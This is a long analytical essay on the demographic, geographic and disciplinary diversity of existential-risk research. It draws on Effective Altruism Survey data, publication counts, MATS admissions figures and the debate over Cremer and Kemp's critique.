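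The funders' response was friendlier than the reviewers had feared. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to pay for serious criticism of the movement's ideas. Other grantmakers said they would not hold the paper against its authors, and one wrote that whoever had predicted otherwise did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Lukas Gloor, a commenter, had doubted that anyone would warn a colleague off criticism for the sake of funding. After speaking privately with Cremer, he said he was convinced that people with a track record in the field had done so, though he thought the pressure varied between parts of the movement. So the fear seems to have been real but at least partly mistaken. It could still have kept people quiet, and nobody in the thread could say how many.

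### The case for hubs

Geographic concentration, at least, may help a small, young field. When a subject has few textbooks or degree courses, newcomers learn much of it by talking to the people developing it. People who live and work in the same few cities can meet often, share unfinished work and start projects together. Defenders of such hubs can accept that the field is uniform. They dispute the critics' fourth claim, because spreading the same few people across many countries could weaken the work.

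The field's history fits this argument. An Oxford administrator became the Cambridge centre's first director, and the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* came out of a four-day workshop. But this history can't show how the field would have developed if it had started with a dozen smaller centres on several continents. Visits, fellowships and conferences could also provide some of the benefits of meeting in person without everyone having to move to England or California.

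Trust is another advantage. One commenter described effective altruism as a high-trust community that had recently become rich, and therefore a tempting target for dishonest people. The commenter suspected that Cremer's post was a bid for sympathy and asked whether anyone who had worked with her could vouch for her. Her former adviser at the Future of Humanity Institute did, and the commenter softened the accusation. Personal acquaintance can work well as a check on character, as it did here, but it puts people without the right contacts at a disadvantage. A critic in Nairobi with the same complaint might have had no adviser in Oxford to speak for her.

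In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer accepts that effective altruists can spread their ideas efficiently by getting around institutional barriers. But she objects that those barriers usually exist to restrain favours and biases, so research that avoids them eventually loses rigour and fairness. Open competitions and outside review are slower than informal arrangements between friends, but they also give people without connections a chance.

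The most specific argument for keeping the circle of researchers small is the need for secrecy. Someone who discovers an easier way to make a lethal virus should not publish it to get a wider range of comments. When one participant in the thread said that people should always argue against bad ideas and never suppress them, another asked whether that included the likeliest ways of making a bioweapon that could kill everyone. Others replied that those would be instructions, not an argument, and that *Democratising Risk* contained nothing close to them. Both points are reasonable. Technical work on pathogens needs a short list of trusted readers, but research on famine, the ethics of extinction or the history of collapse mostly does not. Even for pathogens, caution is a reason to vet people individually, which can be done for researchers of any nationality. Cremer accordingly asked the movement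 to stop treating so much information as hazardous.

### Who benefits and who decides

In another dispute, a commenter complained that money for existential-risk research goes mostly to wealthy Western organisations instead of to the global poor. The commenter with the thesis on democracy replied that the salaries matter much less than the results. COVID-19 drove millions of people in low- and middle-income countries into extreme poverty, and Open Philanthropy had been funding pandemic preparedness for years beforehand. The commenter argued that if governments had taken that work seriously, the poor would have been among the main beneficiaries, regardless of who the researchers were.

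This is a good answer to the charge that the field's demographics show whom it serves. But the original critic, Guy Raveh, pointed out that only the salaries are certain, and that the benefits depend on whether the research is as valuable as its authors believe. Raveh admitted to a personal interest in believing it is, having planned to apply for such a grant. None of this affects the four claims about knowledge, since work that benefits everyone can still overlook a danger. It also doesn't meet the demand for legitimacy, which is about who decides.

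Defenders also disputed the demand for democratic approval of decisions about risk. One asked whether climate philanthropists should then hand over to governments the $5–9 billion they spend each year. Independent central banks are less democratic than elected politicians but appear to produce better results than politicians would. Another commenter argued that present-day voters give future generations no voice, so a field that represents the unborn may correct a bias in democracy. On this view, nobody can decide how much weight longtermists should have in the field without first deciding how far longtermism is right.

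Manheim thought that the comparison with governments missed the point, since Cremer and Kemp's idea of democracy includes consensus among varied experts as well as voting. But he rejected democratic control of grants, arguing that it would rule out hits-based giving, in which a donor backs many long shots hoping a few succeed, and would be bad at finding causes that most people neglect. Another commenter wondered why longtermists should fear a citizens' assembly. If their reasoning is strong, they should be able to persuade a random group of people, and if they can't, their explanations or ideas may need work.

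In later replies on the forum, Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, said that outsiders are entitled to demand answers from the movement because it claims to analyse risk on everyone's behalf. One reader thought this rule perverse, since it would burden people who try to help all of humanity and leave alone those who don't care. The objection is strong while researchers only publish ideas, but it weakens as they come closer to power. Another participant warned that scrutiny would come too late if it began only when the movement was about to write a world constitution.

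### What breadth would cost

Few people have worked for long on engineered pandemics or AI alignment, and the same people do the research and train newcomers. Each programme to recruit more widely takes some of their time and may not work. The Centre for Effective Altruism tells its supporters to avoid "quick fix" strategies for diversity because many interventions fail. People who make this argument doubt the critics' fourth claim, or at least doubt that widening participation would help enough to justify the time it takes.

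Money is also limited. One participant in the thread worried that funders might overcorrect by guaranteeing a share of their grants to poor work because refusing it would look like censorship. That participant supported funding good criticism, but thought that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another asked why a foundation should not favour people who share its aims, as an animal-rights foundation surely may.

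The replies concerned who judges quality. A funder may start by requiring applicants to share one assumption, such as that animals matter morally, and end up, without noticing, rewarding those who reach the conclusions it prefers. The resulting research would be biased, much like a literature in which journals publish only positive results. The shortage of trained people looks less severe if training outside the field counts. Volcanologists, epidemiologists and historians of famine already have relevant expertise, and hiring one of them could take less of a senior researcher's time than training a recent graduate. The shortage argument is stronger in AI alignment, where fewer people outside the field have worked on the central problem.

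### Sharing the concern but not the remedy

Several of these defenders want a more varied field. The Centre for Effective Altruism accepts that a movement based in a few places and professions will miss important perspectives, and it has separately described building a community where Black members belong as an ongoing commitment. The measures it lists for its own hiring include checking for bias and giving heavy weight to trial tasks. The funders who answered Cremer and Kemp preferred to pay for criticism, which would test the field's ideas without necessarily changing who works in it. Both positions are compatible with all four of the critics' claims. The reviewers who thought the field already diverse and the commenters who thought its demographics irrelevant are the ones who deny that there is much to fix.

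Most of Cremer's own proposed reforms also concern funding and governance rather than who the researchers are. The forum post calls for breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, opening funding decisions to scrutiny and giving more people control over grants. The only item about the researchers is a call for a wider range of academic fields. Some commenters found the other reforms impractical, noting that nobody in the movement has the authority to break up a private foundation and that donors are unlikely to give most of their money to people who don't share their values.

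Cremer agreed that the proposals needed more detail but expected the movement to supply it. She says she met MacAskill to discuss them, then sent him concrete steps for testing decentralised funding and offered to advise whoever ran the project. He said he was busy and would forward them to his team, and she says she heard nothing more.

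## Gender, race, age and education: what the surveys show

Critics and defenders of existential-risk research agree that white men do most of it but disagree about whether the proportions are unusual. The main evidence is the Effective Altruism Survey, most of whose respondents are not researchers, and a review of the field's authors by Jehn and colleagues, which covers gender but not race, age or education.

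### Effective altruists since 2014

In the 2024 survey, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described their gender in another way. The share of men was 75.9% in 2014, and nearly all of the decline happened by 2018. Since then it has varied between 66% and 71% with no clear trend, and this variation may reflect only differences in who chose to answer.

The racial mix has changed more:

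| Survey year | Men | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of white respondents fell by 13 percentage points in seven years. In 2024 the next largest group was Asian, at 10.3%, and 4.9% of respondents reported two or more racial identities. All other groups together made up about 10%.

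Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* originally reported that 76% of respondents were white, but the tables in the 2024 results give 81.5% for the same year, evidently because the two treat some answers differently. Comparing the original 76% with the 75% for 2024 would therefore wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed.

The 75% of effective altruists who are white is not a strikingly high share by the standards of the countries that dominate the field. In the latest censuses, about 82% of people in England and Wales and about 60% of Americans were white. However, young people in both places are less often white, and effective altruists are younger than the general population. They are very unrepresentative of humanity as a whole, which is the comparison that matters for the argument about legitimacy.

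The median age of effective altruists also rose, from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. It rose by less than ten years because younger people kept joining. But the average age at joining has increased too, from about 25 in the movement's early years to about 28 among recent recruits. Students now make up a smaller share of respondents, and people with jobs a larger one.

Of the respondents to the 2024 survey, 1,652 named at least one university they had attended. Almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. These figures count every stage of a person's education, so someone who earned a first degree in São Paulo and a master's at Oxford counts as having attended a top university. The movement has done much of its outreach at top universities, so the figures partly reflect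 where it looked for members.

The survey had no question about income, so university is the closest thing it has to a measure of class. *Doing EA Better* claims that the typical effective altruist grew up in a well-off household, which may be true, but the survey data can't confirm it.

The same essay is wrong about politics, or at least uses "centrist" in an unusual way. In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarians. Between 2022 and 2024 the left-wing share shrank and the centre-left share grew. One commenter suspected that left-wingers had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team checked by following the people it could identify in both years. About 77% of the left-wingers from 2022 did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centrists.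 Among the 228 left-wingers who did reappear, 61 had moved to the centre-left. So more of the shift came from people changing their minds than from people leaving. There were too few right-wing respondents to interpret their figures.

### The authors of existential-risk papers

Jehn and colleagues found a similar gender balance among authors, about 75% of whom are men. The share varies widely by subject. It is about 85% for papers on food security and resilience after a catastrophe, and men also heavily outnumber women as authors in the founding texts and in papers on AI and on risk management. Only pandemics and biotechnology come close to parity.

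These differences may reflect where researchers came from. Many people who write about pandemics came from medicine and public health, where women are numerous. Food-security papers began to appear in 2015, directly inspired by the field's founding texts, and a small group writes most of them. Nutrition and crop science are probably not male enough to explain the 85% male share. More likely, the group grew out of an already male field and recruited through its contacts.

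None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Ten random draws from a group that is 75% male would give this result about one time in eighteen. Many of the ten work on food security, however, and for a group that is 85% male the chance rises to about one in five. An all-male top ten is therefore weak evidence of any barrier beyond those that made the field mostly male. It may still matter, since prolific authors often choose collaborators and supervise students.

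### Comparison with the feeder fields

A feeder field is a discipline or industry that existential-risk research recruits from. If existential-risk research merely reflects its feeder fields, its share of men should be similar to theirs.

In recent years women have earned roughly a third of American doctorates in economics and philosophy, and roughly a quarter of those in computer science. Senior people in all three subjects are more often men, because fewer women were earning doctorates when they trained. An author count includes people of every age, so a male share of 75% fits computer science and is only moderately higher than expected for philosophy or economics.

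AI companies are another source of recruits, and they are at least as male. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), which used LinkedIn data, women took 26% of new AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new jobs in other occupations. CIO Dive, drawing on the same research, put women's share at 18% for new "technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at the leading AI laboratories. These figures cover people starting jobs, not everyone employed. Worldwide, women make up 30% of the AI workforce but only 16% of its researchers, according to UN Women figures reported in Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026).

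Existential-risk research as a whole has about the same share of men as computer science and the AI industry, and a somewhat larger share than among people now entering philosophy and economics. Gender therefore gives only weak support to the first of the critics' four claims, that the field is unusually uniform. The support is stronger for the food-security papers, whose authors are much more often men than one would expect for that subject.

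The survey's figures on race can't be compared with the author count, which doesn't record race. They could overstate or understate the share of researchers who are white.

### Who applies and who gets in

Some defenders argue that the imbalance arises before anyone applies for a job. If so, men and women who apply should have similar chances. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* is one of the few tests of this. It covers applications to four cohorts, the last in summer 2026, of an AI safety fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors.

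Women made up 24% of the applicants who gave their gender in the first of these cohorts and 31% in the last. Across all four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met the mentors' standard for admission. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and women did slightly better than men in two cohorts and slightly worse in the other two. Most of the gender imbalance is therefore already present among applicants, rather than created by the fellowship's selection process.

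The analysis is unsigned, compares raw success rates without adjusting for qualifications, and relies on estimates of who met the standard in the two earlier cohorts. Equal success rates could conceal a bias against women if the women who applied were better qualified on average than the men, or a preference for women if they were less qualified. The analysis reaches no firm conclusion about race, because most groups are small and many applicants to one cohort left the question blank.

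Newcomers to AI safety may be less male than the people already there. Women were 28% of those who met the standard in the fellowship's 2026 cohort, while the sample in a 2024 survey of alignment researchers was 84% male. This is only a hint of change, because the groups differ in more than seniority. The fellowship also admits people who work on policy.

Selection can also narrow a field in ways not directly related to gender. MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into the fellowship but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards, and recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. However, mentors rated only the people who were admitted, so the test may still have kept out applicants who would have struggled. MATS also found that references from AI safety organisations counted for more in selection than any other kind. Such references may be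 good evidence of ability, but they are hard to get for capable applicants from cities without any such organisation.

### Who comes back

Recruitment can't explain everything if women arrive and then leave. The best evidence on this comes from London, where organisers of effective altruist events recorded attendance from 2016 to 2018. A regular attendee analysed the records and ran two focus groups in the summer of 2018, and wrote up the results in *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*

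The London events drew 681 men and 601 women. Of these, 473 men and 481 women came exactly once, so about 31% of the men returned, compared with 20% of the women. Seven or more events were attended by 44 men and 12 women. Men made up 60–70% of those at social evenings, while lectures, projects and career coaching were more evenly balanced.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that women simply find effective altruism less interesting, at least in London. A commenter who held that view correctly objected that the focus groups included only committed members and so could not measure interest among the public. The attendance records include everyone who turned up, not just committed members, but they leave out people who never heard of the events or never wanted to go.

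The focus groups aimed to identify the drawbacks of attending. Four men took part in one and three women, including the author, in the other. The two groups gave much the same reasons for coming: the ideas, the company, new knowledge and help with their careers. Their complaints were also similar, and the most common was time. Several people felt ill-informed or not clever enough, and one thought that most people in the movement had PhDs. Regulars found pub conversations repetitive because they kept explaining the same introductory ideas to newcomers.

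Some drawbacks affected only the women. They were feminists, and one had met effective altruists who thought feminism was absurd. They described being clumsily propositioned at social events or getting repeated messages from someone they had met there. One recalled that the men in the room seemed oblivious while a man harassed her. But they said effective altruism was no worse in this respect than other places, and that these experiences had little effect on how often they came. They emphasized time more than the men did, since going to one event meant missing another they would have enjoyed.

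The author chose the participants because they had attended more events than anyone else of their gender. People seriously affected by harassment or hostility had probably already stopped coming. As the author says, interviews with women who left would be much more informative. Findings from seven people in one city in 2018 also can't explain how researchers in Berkeley or Cambridge behave today. The findings did influence one event organiser, who stopped holding pub socials after reading them and gradually moved to events built around ideas and discussion.

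In the 2024 survey, people who had joined the movement recently were more often women, and less often white, than those who had joined earlier. This could mean that recruitment has become more balanced, or that women and people of colour join at a steady rate but leave sooner. The survey alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include people who have left.

Respondents' own expectations weakly suggest that women leave faster than men. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to still be involved in three years' time, men averaged 5.58 and everyone else 5.41. Men were also slightly more satisfied with the community, averaging 7.24 out of 10 against 6.88 for everyone else. White and non-white respondents answered both questions almost identically. Retention is therefore a more plausible part of the explanation for the gender imbalance than for the racial one, though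 the gender differences are small and people don't always do what they expect.

Jehn and colleagues suggest further causes for the gender balance of the literature, including biased professional networks, stereotypes about who is an expert in technical subjects, the strain of combining research with family life, and too few senior women as role models. They take these from research on science in general and do not test them on existential-risk researchers.

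### The disputes of 2023

Two disputes in early 2023 drew more attention to whether the field drives people away. In January, Bostrom apologised for a 1990s mailing-list email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email, but critics thought the apology did not make clear whether he still believed the claim. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. In February, *Time* magazine published accounts of sexual misconduct among effective altruists. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a prominent member of the movement, identified himself as one of the people in the article and apologised. The Centre for Effective Altruism then used about 40 interviews to study the experiences of women and non-binary people in the movement. It shared the results with organisations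 but did not publish them.

Nobody has counted the people who left because of these events. In a follow-up survey of 398 effective altruists at the end of 2023, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. Among the 304 who explained their dissatisfaction, 38% mentioned diversity, inclusion or justice, more than any other subject. Most of them wanted more diversity or complained of racism or sexism, but a few objected that the movement paid too much attention to these issues. Only 3% gave harassment scandals as a very important reason, compared with 13% for the collapse of FTX. People who had already left in anger were unlikely to answer the survey.

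The larger surveys are also ambiguous. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of women who answered the gender question fell by 47%, from 950 to 504, while the number of men fell by 39%. Women may have left faster than men, or may only have been less willing to fill in the survey. 2022 may also have been an unusual year, since the share of women in 2024 was almost the same as in 2020.

### What staff records could settle

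Staff data from the institutes would test the critics' charge more directly than any survey of effective altruists, but very little exists. The Centre for Effective Altruism's figure of 46% women is weak evidence about research jobs. Between 2017 and 2022, one of its employees interviewed women with experience of four organisations, which the employee had chosen because their staff were especially uniform. The four had about three people of colour in total at the time, and the women said it was discouraging for researchers to be mistaken for visitors or administrators. Because of how they were chosen, these organisations can't represent the rest.

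A useful dataset would start by counting staff by gender, race, age and nationality. It would separate researchers from administrators, because an institute can report a balanced staff when most of its administrators are women and most of its researchers are men. It would also have to combine several institutes and several years. If an institute of 40 people recruits from a pool that is 25% female, its share of women could fall anywhere from about 12% to 38% by chance alone. That range includes the figures for both computer science and economics, so a single headcount could not show whether the institute was more male than the fields it recruits from. With 400 people the range narrows to roughly 21–29%, which is enough to distinguish between the two fields' figures.

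The categories would have to match those that universities use for philosophy, computer science and economics, with junior and senior staff listed separately. Otherwise a young institute would look more diverse than an old department simply because its staff trained more recently.

To find out why an institute is uniform, researchers would also need the numbers at each stage, from application to interview, offer and departure, as MATS has published for its applicants. Exit interviews would help fill the largest gap in the London study. Institutes could ask staff about their parents' education and occupations, because critics often say that the field is drawn from the well-off, and neither the author count nor the 2024 survey has the data to check this.

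## Where the work is done

The evidence suggests that existential-risk research is heavily concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom. It is more loosely concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, where critics usually place it.

### Publications by country

According to Jehn and colleagues, authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications on existential and global catastrophic risk. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a substantial number, and few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

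Sundaram and Mani searched a different database, Scopus, for English-language work up to 2024 and got similar results. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 64.8% of the papers, other European countries for 38.8%, Southern and Southeast Asia for 3.6%, South America for 3.4% and Africa for 1.1%. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in two regions counts for both. The searches found at most 586 different documents, so Africa's share is about half a dozen papers. Both studies used the same two English search phrases, so their agreement is not evidence about work in other languages.

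The United States and the United Kingdom have about 5% of the world's people but are prominent in most academic subjects. In recent years they have produced roughly a sixth of the world's science and engineering articles, while China has produced more than a quarter. The American and British share of existential-risk publications is more than three times as large as their share of science and engineering articles. This probably overstates how unusual the field is, because much of its literature is philosophy and social science, where English-speaking countries have a larger share of the international journals than in chemistry or engineering. The field is also small enough for one productive group, such as the one that writes on food security, to shift a country's share.

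### Institutes and cities

The claim that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area is harder to support. Sundaram and Mani list 18 university institutes that study existential or global catastrophic risk, 11 of them American and two British. Only four of the 18 are in Oxford, Cambridge or the Bay Area, and the Oxford one has closed. The others include institutes at Princeton, Johns Hopkins and Arizona State University. But most of these institutes study extinction as only one of several subjects, so the list makes full-time extinction researchers look more widely spread than they are.

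The specialists are more concentrated, though not always in the places critics name. Many of the most prolific authors work, or used to work, at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lives in New York, and the Alliance has its address in Colorado. But people who live far from the hubs can still have ties to them. Baum has been a research affiliate of the Cambridge centre since 2017 and has sat on its advisory board since 2023.

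Effective altruists are more widely spread geographically than the field's authors. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. Together, the two countries accounted for 48% of respondents, compared with about 60% of the field's publications. Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%) came next. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, which had more than four-fifths of the world's population, and about half of them were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

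London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%), but most respondents lived outside the major hubs. These shares partly depend on how hard local organisers press people to answer, especially in small countries. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, accounted for 1.9% of respondents.

### Where members live and where agendas are set

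A movement can have members in many countries while a few people in a few cities decide what it works on. The survey team asked respondents how engaged they were in effective altruism, and the answers varied much more by place than a map of members would suggest:

| Place | Share of all respondents | Share of residents in the top tier of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 41% |
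| Rest of Europe | 32% | 28% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 25% |
| London | 6.7% | 49% |
| Washington | 3.8% | 51% |

In Oxford, where the movement began, the figure was 72%, far above any other hub. British respondents were more engaged than American ones even when Oxford is excluded. Engagement is an imperfect sign of influence, however, because respondents rated themselves, and a devoted volunteer may have no say in which projects go ahead while a single grantmaker decides.

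The field's history is better evidence that a small group set the agenda. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the field to its transhumanist founders, who feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both humanity and the technological utopia they hoped for. Effective altruism later brought in money and researchers, and other scholars joined who shared the founders' worry but not always their reasons. Beard and Hobson think the founders' influence is still visible, because the field concentrates, "arguably disproportionately", on dangers from technologies that many of its members also want to develop, such as AI and biotechnology. Much of the field also still relies on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and on Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence arrives, though neither is necessary for studying extinction.

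Survey respondents in every region ranked causes in roughly the same order, with AI risk and global health near the top and climate change near the bottom. British respondents favoured long-term causes over present-day ones more than Americans did, but by only 0.18 points, when the typical spread within each country was about one point. These similar priorities are consistent with agendas spreading from the hubs, but a simpler explanation is that effective altruism attracts people who already agree with it, wherever they live. Because so few respondents live in poor countries, the survey provides little evidence about whether a Kenyan or Bangladeshi membership would have other priorities.

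### Work in other languages and under other names

Sundaram and Mani state that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but two of the four university institutes they list as devoted mainly to the subject are in Asia: the Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability at Kyoto University and the Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity at Peking University. They may not have counted these because neither name contains "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", but that standard would also exclude Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

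Both publication counts might miss work in Japanese on "human survivability" from the Kyoto school, and work in French from two groups on Sundaram and Mani's list, Institut Momentum and an observatory of people's experiences of collapse.

Elsewhere, work that uses the field's vocabulary is easiest to find in Latin America. The think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, whose name means "global catastrophic risks", studies these risks from a Latin American perspective. Some of the Spanish-language material was first published in English, including the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which Mónica Ulloa Ruiz translated. In China, besides the Peking centre, Concordia AI in Beijing works on the safety of advanced AI.

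India and Africa have relevant work that is mostly not called existential-risk research. Sundaram and Mani's list includes Pugwash, an international network of scientists who have worked against nuclear war since the 1950s, and its national affiliates, one of which is in New Delhi. It also includes the African Centre for Disaster Studies in South Africa, which usually studies disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe. These organisations study some of the same dangers as existential-risk researchers but mostly don't ask whether humanity would survive, so whether they belong to the field depends on how it is defined.

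Only a very large missing literature would overturn the finding that two countries dominate. If American and British authors write 60% of the counted work, the uncounted work from other countries would have to equal the whole counted literature to bring their share down to 30%. That much uncounted work is implausible for research that explicitly discusses human extinction or global catastrophe. It is quite plausible for research on epidemics, famine and nuclear war in general, but a count that included Chinese epidemiology would also have to include American epidemiology. The wider the definition, the closer each country's share of the count would come to its share of world research.

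Rethink Priorities runs the survey in English, and most writing about effective altruism is also in English, so people who discuss the same ideas only in Portuguese or Chinese are unlikely to come across it. The 7% from low- and middle-income countries therefore reflects the reach of an English-speaking movement and may understate interest in the subject there.

### How concentration keeps itself going

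In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard asked how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it, and tied this to debates about representation and accountability. They drew partly on their own experience and offered no definitive answers. Jehn and colleagues found that the field's main organisations were mostly still the ones the 2022 paper had highlighted. This is only modest evidence of persistence, since the papers are three years apart and describe a literature that had built up over two decades.

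Jehn and colleagues accept that having a few central organisations makes it easier to meet, but add that this concentration makes it hard for many researchers outside the United States and the United Kingdom to start working on the subject. The first difficulty is finding a job. A volcanologist in Jakarta can find work in her own city studying eruptions, but probably not studying whether one could end civilisation. To be paid for that, she will have to move or find an employer who lets her work remotely.

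Many people in the movement have moved abroad. In the 2024 survey, 34.1% of respondents living in the United Kingdom came from another country, compared with 12.4% of those in the United States. Migrants in these two countries made up about one in eleven of all respondents. Some had moved from one of the two to the other, and many probably moved for reasons unconnected with existential risk. In Switzerland, 62% of respondents came from abroad, mostly from Germany or France. Still, when an experienced researcher leaves São Paulo for London, São Paulo loses someone who could have supervised students or started a group, which gives later graduates there even more reason to leave.

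Visa rules make it harder for people from some countries to take jobs in existential-risk research. In Britain, an employer generally needs a government licence to sponsor a skilled worker from abroad. Cambridge sponsors workers routinely, but getting a licence is a serious burden for a new think tank with five staff. In the United States, companies must enter an annual lottery for the main skilled-worker visa, the H-1B, though universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt. These rules apply to every field, but they do more damage in a young one with few employers, because an applicant who fails to get a visa in one country may have nowhere else to apply.

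Language and personal contacts matter even to people who don't relocate. Sundaram and Mani report that some of the field's writing circulates in Google Documents, which hides it from newcomers and from anyone counting the literature. Reading one of these documents requires knowing someone who has it. A reader in Dakar who works mainly in French also faces a language barrier.

The field has no journal of its own. Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers, but each serves only part of the field. They recommend new conferences, possibly new journals, and more priority for geographic diversity. A journal would let people with no contacts in the field submit work to editors who know the subject. A conference would help them only if they could afford to get there and could enter the country without a long wait for a visa.

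### After the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford lost the field's oldest dedicated institute when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Sundaram and Mani list four university institutes as devoted mainly to these risks, and the three still open are in Cambridge, Kyoto and Peking. By that narrow measure, most of the remaining institutes are in East Asia, although little of the counted literature comes from there. The closure will affect publication counts slowly, because the institute's papers stay in the databases and its former researchers can keep publishing from elsewhere.

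Effective altruists remained in Oxford after the closure, and they were the most engaged group in the survey that year. The institute's AI governance research group had already left the university in 2021, when it became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which now works from London.

Jobs in AI safety research are mostly in the Bay Area and London. The main employers are the Californian companies and non-profits, Google DeepMind, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The last two are in London, where the American companies also have offices. The MATS fellowship trains people in Berkeley and London. Oxford and Cambridge matter less in this part of the field than critics usually suggest.

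The shift from universities to companies and government also changes who can enter the field. To hire a foreign researcher, an American company may need to win a visa lottery that a university can avoid. Jobs at the AI Security Institute usually require security clearance, which depends partly on how long the applicant has lived in Britain. But AI companies can spend far more than a philosophy faculty on lawyers, relocation and salaries, so they can hire foreigners whom a small institute could not afford to sponsor.

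## Which disciplines are present and which are scarce

Philosophers supplied the basic concepts of existential-risk research, but most of the field's papers now deal with subjects in which philosophers have no special expertise. Cremer and Kemp claim that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. The evidence fits this claim better than it fits critics' common, broader description of the field as a branch of philosophy.

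### The ten clusters

When Jehn and colleagues grouped papers by the works they cite, they ended up with ten clusters:

| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions and types of risk, ways of estimating it, duties to future generations, space settlement |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of human control over AI, military uses, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
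| Climate change | Routes from warming to global catastrophe, conflict, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight |
| Governance | International law and institutions, innovation policy, control of geoengineering |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, the history of epidemics, diseases that spread from animals, attitudes to risk |
| Transhumanism | Altering human beings to make them more moral, longer lifespans |
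| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a loss of sunlight or infrastructure, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread between systems, supply chains, regulating new technology |
| Reasoning and risk | Psychological biases, rare events, the effect of fiction on people's fears |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, structured surveys of coming developments, artificial life |

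Judging by subject, the foundations and transhumanism clusters and some of the AI papers are mainly philosophical. The rest draw on climate science, law, medicine, engineering, economics, psychology and biology. But the clusters don't always match their authors' disciplines. For example, *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Ord, is in the food-security cluster.

The foundations and governance clusters dominated from 2000 to 2010, when the literature was tiny. Since then, papers have spread more evenly across subjects. Work on food security began in 2015, and papers on pandemics jumped in 2020, when output in every other cluster fell or stayed flat. AI now accounts for about a quarter of each year's papers, with climate change close behind. Other young fields have broadened in the same way, including research on degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink.

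Some of this breadth is superficial. In most clusters, authors mention existential risk and then study something else. The exception is food security, which grew out of the founding texts. Most of the pandemic papers use the term loosely for any grave danger. An epidemiologist who uses the phrase "existential risk" once makes the field look more varied without bringing much epidemiology into its debates. Only two of the climate papers examine what would make climate change an existential risk, and one of those only sets thresholds, calling warming above 3°C catastrophic and above 5°C worse than catastrophic.

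Sundaram and Mani found that Scopus classified most of the documents in their searches as social science. This is weak evidence about the authors' disciplines, because Scopus assigns subjects by journal. A philosopher's paper in *Futures*, for example, would count as social science.

### What the leading authors studied

Neither publication count records what authors studied, so the best check is the biographies of the most prominent ones. The two most published, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, have doctorates in geography and civil engineering respectively. Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist in Belgrade, is also among the most prolific. Many of the other prolific authors write on food security. A geographer, two engineers, a climatologist and an economist wrote one of that cluster's two founding papers, published in 2015.

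Philosophers are more prominent among the most cited authors. Jehn and colleagues identify the leading works as Bostrom's 2002 paper, Ord's *The Precipice*, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Ćirković. Bostrom and Ord both have doctorates in philosophy, though Bostrom also studied physics and computational neuroscience, and Ord computer science.

Five people can't represent the whole field, and a degree is an imperfect guide to what someone writes. For example, Baum, the geographer, is the most prolific author in the foundations cluster, where he has argued, as a philosopher might, that people who care only about the near future already have reason to support most measures against global catastrophe.

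Philosophers influence the field mainly through definitions, which partly determine what counts as a risk. Authors in most of the newer subjects still cite the founding texts, probably for their definitions. Under Bostrom's definition, as Cremer and Kemp point out, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, though an ecologist might consider that outcome a success.

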